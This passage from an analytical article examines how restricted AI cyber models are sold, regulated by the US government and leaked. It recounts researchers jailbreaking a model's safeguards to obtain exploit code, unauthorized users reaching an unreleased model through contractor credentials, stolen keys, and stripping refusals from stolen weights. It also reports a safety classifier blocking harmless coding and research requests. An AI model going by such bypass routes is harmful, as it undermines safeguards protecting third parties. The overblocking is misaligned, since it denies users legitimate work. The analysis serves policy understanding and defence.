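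The NSA already uses versions of Mythos experimentally, according to officials who spoke to The New York Times. It tests the defences of US military networks and evaluates how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Most of Anthropic's security customers get Mythos to protect their own systems, while the NSA is also assessing its use against foreign ones.

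### Can government contracts pay for restraint?

Few contract values are public. One exception is Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, which became the subject of a dispute in February. According to Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, government contracts account for less than 1% of its annual revenue. By thezvi's reading of the accounts, the company's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $35 billion in the 12 months to September 2026. Governments pay Anthropic less than $46 million a year if the 1% refers to 2025, or less than $350 million if it refers to the later period.

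Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company "still relies heavily on federal contracts", but the prospectus contradicts this, at least on revenue.

Sums of this size can't directly cover the cost of restraint. In the earlier invented example, a developer with 1,000 in revenue had a net cost of restraint of 52. Government contracts worth less than 1% of revenue would bring in less than 10, and some of that would come from sales for ordinary office work that the developer would have made anyway. OpenAI has no comparable dispute with the Pentagon and may earn a larger share of its revenue from governments, but that share would have to be several times larger than 1% to change the conclusion.

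A government can affect an AI company's revenue much more by influencing what private customers spend than through its own contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's warning to investors that its fight with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Losing 3% of its revenue would cost Anthropic more than three times what all its government contracts bring in.

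### The dispute with the Defense Department

The US military had used Anthropic's models in its Venezuela and Iran operations. When the Defense Department renegotiated its contract with Anthropic, it wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI wasn't yet good enough for such weapons and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with the technology, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

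The talks failed on 27 February. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually associated with foreign suppliers such as Huawei. The designation followed in March. Trump and Hegseth allowed six months to phase out the tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By mid-June the Defense Department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune (2026) reports.

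But the government kept making exceptions, evidently because officials wanted the capability more than they wanted to enforce the ban. The NSA, part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic, was testing Mythos by April. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that soon afterwards the White House was drafting guidance to help agencies get around the designation and adopt the company's new models.

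The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August (the date given in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*), a federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in late October Nolan described the challenge as continuing.

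This dispute was about how the military may use a general model, not about cyber or biology blocks. It still matters for trusted access programmes, because they depend on the seller being able to set conditions. Like a bank, the Pentagon could buy from someone else if it disliked Anthropic's conditions, but it could also damage Anthropic's business with other customers.

### How the government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5

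Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, it received an export control directive barring foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would switch off both models for everyone, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

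The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic says the directive gave no details. The company traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a product. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also says that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found both Anthropic's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that had prompted its order. But Anthropic was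 defending its product, and the government hadn't given a comparable technical account.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government to express concern. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a first group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the suspension. Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

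To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, so some customers lost useful work because of a fix for a problem that Anthropic considered minor. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. Those resources add to what the company spends on restriction.

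Anthropic's public statements about the suspension gave no figure for lost sales, but we can make a rough guess. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $183 million a day. Suppose Fable would have brought in 11% of revenue in June, the share of business spending it had more than two months after launch. Nineteen days without it would then have affected between $190 million and $380 million of sales. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and many customers could use Opus instead.

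Anthropic may have worried more about the threat to its share sale. Semafor observed that shares are hard to sell at a valuation near $1 trillion when a key product isn't on the market. That gave the company a strong reason to settle quickly, even if it believed the order was wrong.

The order also gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that the order risked teaching them not to build their future on American AI. A hospital in Spain could pass every check and still lose access to the model overnight. Developers could limit the damage from another order by recording users' nationality in advance. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says that AI developers and their customers need to consider such controls. These would let a developer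 keep serving Americans but make vetting more expensive, and the hospital would still lose access.

### Deciding who else gets access

The government let 100 organisations have Mythos before everyone else, the same kind of early access that Anthropic had given in April through Project Glasswing. It took on a similar role at OpenAI that week, when OpenAI agreed to its request to limit GPT‑5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it didn't want such releases to become the long-term arrangement. It released the models publicly in July.

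The government was already building a more regular process. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that in effect staggers the release of the most capable models. A participating developer gives the government a new model up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. A group of "trusted partners" gets it next, which gives them time to find and fix flaws in their systems before the public gets the model. Under trusted access, by contrast, a customer gets weaker safeguards for as long as it stays approved.

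The process starts with a classified test of a model's hacking ability. The Treasury, the NSA and the US cyber defence agency CISA had 60 days to develop the test and the voluntary scheme, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The director of the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The executive order forbids a mandatory licensing system, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) says a developer can release its model without government approval.

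Developers can't opt out of the NSA's judgement. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that officials may or may not tell a developer how they assessed its model. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects to a benchmark "you can't see or contest". A developer may therefore have trouble explaining to customers why the government considers its model dangerous, or showing that the government is wrong.

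In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was starting to dictate which companies could use new frontier models (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* says the denial is hard to reconcile with what had just happened to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both claims could be partly true. A request from officials isn't legally an approval process, but a company is unlikely to refuse such a request just after watching a rival lose its main product for 19 days.

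The White House finished the framework by early August and showed it to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework requires developers to store the models in high-security environments and log who uses them. It splits the review among several officials rather than giving it to one office. But who would count as a trusted partner was still unclear, as was whether foreign governments could qualify. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House didn't plan to publish the framework, so companies outside the process would have to guess at its contents.

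The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. A bank that gets a month to repair its software is safer than a competitor that gets none, and a security firm could use the month to improve its products before its rivals see the model. Without published criteria, firms that already have contacts in Washington are likely to do best.

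In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished. Kosiba's remarks in August had left unclear whether the scheme was fully operational or whether any developer had provided a model through it.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its least restricted cyber tier, in collaboration with US officials. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and list what they can't do with the tier below. "Collaboration" could mean that officials only advise or that they can reject an applicant.

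A European grid operator seeking Specialized Access has to explain which critical systems it will test, and US officials take part in the review. Even if the operator trusts Anthropic, it may not want to tell the US government where it is looking for weaknesses.

### Does official involvement help?

The best reason to involve a government is that it knows things a developer doesn't. An intelligence agency may know that a security firm with all the right paperwork is a front for foreign spies, which a developer wouldn't learn from checking accreditations or registers. Developers also see attacks that officials don't, and Anthropic has promised to notify the government about significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns, and to share its threat reports before publishing them.

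Government testing can also help check developers' claims about their own models. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, and all five leading US developers had agreed to let it test models before release. But the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. If the reports are true, the government still benefits from the tests, but customers must again rely on developers' claims.

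A separate argument concerns legitimacy, because giving someone an exploit-writing model affects people who never bought it, and they can vote out a government but not Anthropic's management. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a Georgetown security research centre, told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that neither side should have full control. She wants a technically capable agency that works closely with companies, as well as outside audits and legal liability. Even after the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

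Critics worry that access will depend on political favour. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks the June order is broadly a step in the right direction. But he told The Register, in *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, that its vague criteria give the executive wide discretion that it could use against companies. In August a federal court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, which shows that his concern is realistic, even though the designation later survived on appeal.

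It is less clear that the export order was also retaliation. Hegseth publicly welcomed it as proof that he had been right to drop Anthropic. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT‑5.6, which suggests they were worried about the models themselves and not only about Anthropic. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a binding order three days after its own.

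Another objection is that the government competes with the people it is supposed to protect. The NSA decides which models the early-access scheme covers, and government agencies may get those models before anyone else. The NSA is also evaluating how well Mythos finds weaknesses in foreign networks. If an NSA analyst used a new model to find a flaw in common software, the agency would have to choose between telling the manufacturer and keeping the flaw secret to use for spying. Telling the manufacturer would make hospitals that use the software safer, but the hospitals have no say in the choice.

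*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how governments are moving questions about access out of open politics and into national security. This is worse for foreign customers than dealing with a company, because they can negotiate with Anthropic or switch suppliers, but they can't vote in the United States and may never see the criteria that excluded them.

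The White House told developers in August that the scheme wouldn't include open-weight models. On the same day, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). A developer that vets its customers may therefore face more official scrutiny than one that gives a similar model to everybody.

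Governments have useful knowledge to contribute, but the US process in 2026 gave applicants little protection against arbitrary decisions. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would help, as would giving the reviews to an agency that doesn't use the models for spying. CAISI is an obvious candidate because it already tests models, but it lacks permanent legal standing, and as of May Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would give it that standing.

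## What is sold, at what price, and what it has earned

Governments buy too little to pay for restraint, so most of the money has to come from companies. A company can apply to use the restricted version itself, or it can buy results, such as a penetration-test report or a list of patches, from someone who runs the model. Customers who buy only results never give the model instructions, so the seller can serve some it would not approve for direct access.

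### Selling results instead of access

Anthropic sorts the client work for which security firms need separate approval into three categories:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff run Claude and review the work before the client gets it. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
- A constrained product, which customers use without directing the model or seeing its raw output, has to be for defensive security work.
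- An unconstrained product is anything else, such as a security chatbot that takes whatever questions customers type. Anthropic doesn't accept applications for these yet.

Suppose a regional hospital wants to know whether criminals could reach its patient records. It has no testers of its own, so it couldn't qualify for Red Team Access, but it can hire a testing firm that offers a managed service. The firm's staff attack the hospital's network with Claude's help and write a report. The hospital doesn't need an Anthropic account. If the firm has 50 such clients, Anthropic can reach all of them by vetting only the firm.

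The firm must register each service or product separately, and a named company officer must sign off on each one. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Constrained products must keep data retention on, and Anthropic currently accepts them only at the Defense Access level. A customer who found a way to steer such a product would therefore still face the safeguards that interrupted 46 of 50 trials in Anthropic's test.

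Anthropic also sells a constrained product of its own, Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2. Companies on its Enterprise plan can use it without joining the verification programme. Once an administrator turns it on, a user picks a code repository. Mythos scans it and returns a list of flaws, each with a standard category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix. The user applies fixes in Claude Code, which runs on whichever models the company already has, and a person has to approve every patch. OpenAI's Codex Security also searches a customer's code for flaws and proposes fixes.

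These products limit what a thief can do with a stolen login. A thief with a Red Team account could ask Mythos for an exploit against almost any system, while one with a Claude Security account would get a list of flaws in one company's code. That list could be disastrous for the company, but the thief couldn't tell Mythos to turn the flaws into a working attack. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns, but a patient attacker might copy open-source code into their own repository and use the tool to look for flaws in software that other people run.

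It is hard to tell how much of Claude Security's revenue comes from the restricted capability, because Anthropic was already offering the product before it made Mythos 5 available for the scans in August. If customers would have bought nearly as many scans from the earlier version, using Mythos 5 adds little to P, the earlier formula's term for extra revenue from constrained products.

Security vendors may also keep much of what clients pay when they build Mythos into their own products. Suppose a vendor charges $20,000 for a test that uses $2,000 of tokens. Anthropic receives a tenth of the price, and the vendor keeps the rest to cover its staff and profit. In exchange, the vendor finds the clients, supports them and checks the work, which Anthropic would otherwise have to do.

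### What customers can buy on each plan

Some of the return may come from moving customers onto larger plans. Anthropic sells Claude Security, its ready-made scanner, only to Enterprise customers. A company on the Team plan can apply for Defense Access and use Mythos on its own code, but it has to upgrade to Enterprise to get the scanner. It doesn't have to upgrade to apply for Red Team Access, because it can open an API account and pay for what it uses.

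The Enterprise plan also lets administrators limit the restricted version to particular roles. For a bank with 5,000 employees and 20 security testers, this control could be reason enough to pay for the larger plan. A company that has a committed contract with Anthropic and buys Mythos through a cloud provider must accept a private offer before its access starts, which gives Anthropic's sales staff a chance to discuss the rest of the account.

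Individual defenders probably bring in much less. Subscribers to the Max and Ultra plans can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined. An approved researcher who stays within that limit pays the same subscription as before, so their work uses Anthropic's computers without adding revenue, unless approval persuades them to keep subscribing or to buy extra credits. On the cheaper Pro plan, Mythos is available only with extra credits.

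### No extra charge for looser safeguards

Anthropic has cut the price of its restricted models twice. The last column of this table gives the cost of reading 10 million tokens of code and writing half a million tokens of findings, the same job as in the earlier example:

| Month in 2026 | Restricted model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
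| April | Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | $312.50 |
| June | Mythos 5 | $10 | $50 | $125 |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $100 |

The price has fallen 68% in seven months, so a customer now has to use just over three times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue.

Anthropic doesn't charge approved customers for looser safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched at the same price, and the list prices of the 5.2 versions also match. But approved customers can pay double, at $16 and $80, for a fast mode.

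Anthropic could probably charge a premium for Mythos. A firm that bills a client thousands of dollars for a penetration test would hardly notice paying $200 for tokens instead of $100. But the premium might raise less revenue than expected, because customers would move their ordinary work to Fable and pay extra only for the work that Fable blocks. Anthropic may also want to avoid appearing to profit from its own restrictions, particularly when many of the people affected are defending hospitals and power grids.

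Equal prices also greatly weaken a bad incentive. If Mythos cost twice as much as Fable, Anthropic could earn more whenever a false block pushed a customer into the verification programme, so it would have less reason to fix the classifier. At equal prices, Anthropic earns nothing extra per token when a task moves from Fable to Mythos, and it loses the sale if the blocked customer gives up instead of applying. Some incentive remains, because a blocked customer might upgrade to an Enterprise plan.

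### How much access the developers give away

Anthropic says it committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and other participants in the Mythos research preview, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August it added the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help patch open-source software. OpenAI's $10 million in credits was a tenth of what Anthropic set aside for Glasswing.

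At April prices, the $100 million in credits would have paid for 320,000 jobs like the one in the table. If Anthropic had divided the credits equally among 200 organisations, each would have received $500,000. Some members could have used Mythos for months without paying, so even heavy use in spring and early summer may have brought in little money.

The cost of the credits to Anthropic depends on what the members would have done without them. If a large bank would have bought the tokens anyway, Anthropic gave up the full price. If a volunteer group could not have afforded them, Anthropic lost only the cost of running the model. Assuming, as before, that running the model costs 40% of revenue, $100 million in credits used entirely by such groups would cost Anthropic $40 million.

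Credits can also work like a free trial. A security team that spends six months building its tools around Mythos may keep using it when it has to pay, even if a competitor offers something similar. That is more likely for JPMorganChase than for a nonprofit that maintains a code library. The Defender Advantage Fund is less likely to produce paying customers because it mainly supports open-source projects with little money of their own. The fund's cost is also not purely a cost of restricting access, since recipients get general Claude credits and a developer that didn't restrict its models might fund such work for the goodwill.

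### What Anthropic has reported

On 2 November, Anthropic amended its share-sale prospectus to add third-quarter results. Revenue for the quarter was $16.96 billion, slightly more than the $16.8 billion in earlier reports. With the $16.3 billion from the first half, nine-month revenue came to $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

Neither press coverage of Anthropic's prospectus nor thezvi's close reading of it seems to give separate revenue figures for Mythos, the verification programmes or Claude Security. Hindustan Times reports that the prospectus mentions trusted access, but as a safeguard against misuse. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* notes that the amendment also leaves out revenue for October. Anthropic opened Mythos to applications from security teams that month, so the published accounts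 stop just before the programme became much larger. Comparable figures for OpenAI's Daybreak don't seem to be public either.

Even a separate revenue total for Mythos would be hard to interpret. Mythos does everything that Fable does at the same price, so an approved bank might run all its coding work on Mythos for convenience. It would then spend a large sum on the restricted version, but it would have spent most of that on Fable if it hadn't been approved. To measure the revenue that trusted access recovers, Anthropic would have to count only the work that Fable would have blocked.

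We can still put rough limits on the answer by applying the earlier formula, R = a × u × D + P, to Anthropic's third quarter. Only the company's total revenue is reported, and everything else is assumed.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful demand for the restricted capability, D, as a share of total revenue | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| D in dollars | $170 million | $509 million | $1,018 million |
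| Share approved, a | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Share let through, u | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Constrained products, P | $0 | $10 million | $50 million |
| Revenue recovered, R | $14 million | $112 million | $559 million |
| R as a share of total revenue | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.3% |

P is small in all three cases because Claude Security started running on Mythos only on 21 August. If 10,000 companies had each bought one $100 scan a week from then through the end of September, they would have spent about $6 million. Real scans may use many more tokens, since an AI agent often reads the same file several times. But some of the money would have gone to the older version of the product anyway.

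About 200 organisations had direct access to Mythos in June, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). To produce the high case on their own, they would have to spend an average of $2.5 million each per quarter on restricted work, or about $10 million a year. Financial Express reports that only around 250 customers spent that much with Anthropic in total in the 12 months to September. Glasswing's members include nonprofits, hospitals and utilities, which are unlikely to spend that much on security scans alone.

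The middle case requires an average of about $500,000 per customer a quarter, which is plausible for Microsoft but a lot for a regional water company. The low case requires only $68,000. The actual average would be lower in each case, because this check leaves out security teams that had looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, which also count as trusted access. A few very large customers could raise the average. Even so, the high case looks like a generous ceiling for the quarter, and the true figure is probably closer to the middle case or below it.

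The cost of restriction is S, the revenue lost to false blocks, conditions and delay. If S was a third of D, as in the earlier invented example, trusted access recovered about 6% of that lost revenue in the low case, 16% in the middle case and 41% in the high case, before programme costs. A hundred staff at an assumed $500,000 each a year would cost $12.5 million a quarter, nearly all the revenue in the low case. Credits would reduce the recovery further. The $100 million Glasswing commitment alone is almost as large as the quarter's recovered revenue in the middle case.

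The high rate is the least believable, because it would mean that Anthropic had approved half of all lawful demand while most security teams were still waiting to apply for Mythos. So through September, the programme probably recovered well under half of what the restriction cost. The rate could have risen a lot since then, because Anthropic now takes applications and has a backlog of them.

Anthropic doesn't need this revenue to stay in business. Its share sale in November was expected to bring the company about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That is more than 140 times the high case for the programme's quarterly revenue, so the company could afford to run the programme at a loss for years.

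### Large customers may matter more than the programme's own sales

The biggest return from trusted access may come from keeping customers who would otherwise leave. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of roughly $550 million per customer per quarter. Keeping one such customer would be worth about as much as the whole programme earns in the high case.

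Many of Anthropic's customers can also leave easily, because they have no long-term contract. But a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter presumably uses Claude for much more than security work, and replacing Claude everywhere would be expensive. The programme helps keep such a customer only if the customer would otherwise have left over the blocks. So far, no company has publicly said it would leave for that reason.

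Growth within existing accounts may matter too. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. More than half of the customers who had spent at least $100,000 over the previous year used both the company's developer platform and one of its applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025. A security team that gets good results from Mythos could help persuade the rest of its company to try other Claude products. But coding tools and office work were also growing quickly, so these figures would be high even if trusted access had contributed nothing.

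Refusing to sell something can win customers. Anthropic makes about 80% of its revenue from other businesses, according to TechCentral.ie's *Guillaume Princen, Anthropic*. Princen, an Anthropic executive, says many people started using Claude because of the company's position in the Pentagon dispute. But Krishna Rao, its finance chief, warned in court documents that the government's response could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue this year. Both had reasons to choose those claims, since Princen was promoting the company and Rao was describing the harm it had suffered. The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so we can't infer from it whether a bank trusts Anthropic more because Fable won't write exploits.

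### Is the danger a sales pitch?

Critics can reasonably ask whether Anthropic restricted the models to make them look impressive. In April, Fortune (2026) called the restriction an unusual stance for a company reported to be preparing to sell shares, but one that could pay off in the long run. Anthropic was then worth around $380 billion, and its market value reached about $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November. A much more obvious reason for the increase is that revenue for the first nine months was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, though a reputation for building models too powerful to release might also have helped.

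The timing of some announcements also looks convenient. *Anthropic Opens Claude Mythos To 150 Companies* points out that Anthropic expanded Glasswing one day after it filed confidentially for its share sale. A commentator quoted in an article reposted by Low (2026) called it clever marketing to tell people they can't have a model because it is too strong, adding, "Nothing sparks a stronger desire than withholding." But the commentator also said that Mythos was a real development and that Anthropic was right to treat it seriously.

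The NSA, which has no stake in Anthropic's sales, kept testing Mythos after its own department had blacklisted the company. If the danger were mostly invented, we would expect the agency to lose interest once it had used the model. Its continued testing is therefore better evidence of the model's ability than Anthropic's count of the flaws its partners found, although it doesn't show that the public would be in danger without the blocks.

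Marketing is also a poor explanation for the parts of the restriction that hurt Anthropic's business. The company got most of the publicity in April, when it announced a powerful model that few people could use. It gained much less from blocking a gene-therapy researcher's questions in November or from keeping a data retention rule that drove away banks. If publicity were the main purpose, Anthropic could have dropped these measures once the announcement had drawn attention.

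### Could Anthropic have been short of chips?

Alternatively, Anthropic may have restricted Mythos because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. A company in that position might admit a few important customers and present the limit as caution.

Capacity was a problem in 2026. Anthropic spent $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable. The company said a main cause of its operating loss that quarter was $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than capacity bought under multiyear contracts. The loss was $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Growth also slowed that quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

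However, Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the general public throughout that expensive quarter. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so answering a request takes about as much computing power with either. A chip shortage would give Anthropic a reason to raise prices or limit everyone's use, but not to block exploit writing while allowing equally long requests to write a video game. The company does ration use as we would expect in a shortage. Max and Ultra subscribers can use only part of their allowance on Fable and Mythos combined, whatever the subject.

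The explanation is more plausible for April. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Mythos 5, which would make sense if it was expensive to run or if Anthropic wanted to discourage heavy use. In the nine weeks before Fable came out, the company could have been building safeguards, acquiring more chips, or both.

Anthropic gives a simpler reason for the restriction. It says people could misuse these models' skills in cybersecurity and biology to create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, so it built Fable with safeguards in those areas. This reason fits what Fable blocks better than marketing or a lack of chips does. OpenAI gives similar reasons and has set similar limits, even though the two companies have different computing suppliers and finances. Marketing and capacity may still have influenced the timing, the first price and the amount of publicity.

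Concern about liability fits the pattern too, because an exploit or a virus is much more likely to lead to a ruinous lawsuit than a bad spreadsheet is. According to CBS News, Anthropic told investors that it may not be able to insure itself adequately, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that can't insure against this risk would have to bear the losses itself, which would give it a commercial reason to keep the blocks even if vetted sales recovered only a small part of what the blocks cost.

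## How restricted capabilities leak

A restriction reduces a developer's sales, and it adds little safety if the people it excludes get the capability anyway. They can get it by using someone else's access, stealing the model, training another model on its answers, or exploiting what defenders produce with it, such as patches. A developer can switch off a stolen account within minutes of finding it, but can't recall a stolen model, a trained copy or a published patch.

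### The outsiders who used Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model for a few dozen chosen organisations. A handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), and had been using it regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg published. Tech Brew (2026) notes that the group had Mythos before CISA, the US cyber defence agency, did.

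One member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group used that person's credentials, The Decoder reports. According to Fortune (2026), the group found the model by guessing from Anthropic's past practices, which it knew from information other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

The evidence that the group got in is good, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it included screenshots and a live demonstration. What the group did next is less certain. The Decoder mentions harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and no cyberattacks. But this comes from an unnamed source, who would have had good reason to play down the group's activities if they belonged to it. The source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

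CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic confirmed an investigation and had found no breach beyond the vendor's environment. Such vendors help Anthropic develop its models and aren't Project Glasswing customers, so even perfect vetting of Glasswing's members wouldn't have stopped the group.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the access from journalists rather than its own monitoring. Monitoring software has little to flag when a contractor uses a valid login. The developer would have to notice that the work didn't fit the job, for example that a contractor hired to test models was building websites. Once it knows, it can cancel the credentials immediately. It isn't clear when this group lost its access.

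### Stolen, resold and misused accounts

Criminals also take over the accounts of ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They took one victim's AI keys from its software suppliers, then used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The victim could have secured all its own logins and still lost the key. Anthropic's account controls for approved security firms mostly cover the firm's own staff and devices, so a careless supplier could expose a Mythos account in the same way.

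The developer might notice a stolen key because requests start coming from unfamiliar places or concern unfamiliar targets. It can cancel the key, but a determined user may come back with another. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that resold Claude to life-science researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

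Trusted access has an advantage here, because someone who loses a verified account can't replace it with a new email address. They would need another registered business with its own record of security work, or they would have to steal access from another approved customer. But special programmes also attract fraud. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) listed security research programmes among the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, and said the company had tightened verification for them.

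An approved employee can also misuse the model without stealing anything. A ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, that person could probably also earn the CVE credit that Anthropic accepts as evidence of security work.

Misuse by an approved tester is especially hard to spot, because attacking systems is the tester's job. The developer can check whether a target belongs to one of the tester's clients only if it knows who those clients are. Otherwise, it may not find out about the misuse until a victim complains. It can then end the tester's access, but the tester keeps any exploit the model has already written.

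Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cyber rules. Its September review found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. This is only mildly reassuring, because the review covered cases up to August, when few organisations had Mythos, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had detected.

### Getting past the public version's blocks

Some people will try to get past the public version's safeguards instead of applying for access. Before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal bypass, meaning a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. Within days of the launch, outside researchers got past the safeguards on a narrower set of requests.

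*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude's safeguards with those of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. In simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but didn't work on the safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. An attacker who failed with simple techniques could also try more complicated ones.

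A developer can look for bypasses in the requests it stores, for example by finding accounts that were blocked many times in a row and then got an answer. It can update the classifier for every user at once, since the model runs on the developer's systems or those of its cloud partners, but it can't take back answers the model has already given.

### Stealing the model itself

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Someone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's classifiers, user limits or monitoring. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so anyone who stole Fable's weights would have everything that Anthropic sells only to vetted customers.

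Safeguards trained into the model would offer some protection, but probably not for long. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3 to weaken its refusals, and that it still did most of its normal tasks. Someone who stole the weights of Astra, which OpenAI trained to refuse dangerous requests, could presumably try the same thing.

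Anthropic's share-sale prospectus warns investors that foreign states or company insiders could gain access to its models. A spy might take a job there under a false identity, or someone might pressure an existing employee, CBS News reports. A prospectus lists risks, so the warning doesn't show that anyone has tried to do this. But Anthropic considered the danger serious enough to delay training a new model.

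Running such a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware, so the most likely thief of its weights is a government or a big company. Stolen logins are therefore a bigger worry than stolen weights for misuse by ordinary criminals, unless the thief publishes the model.

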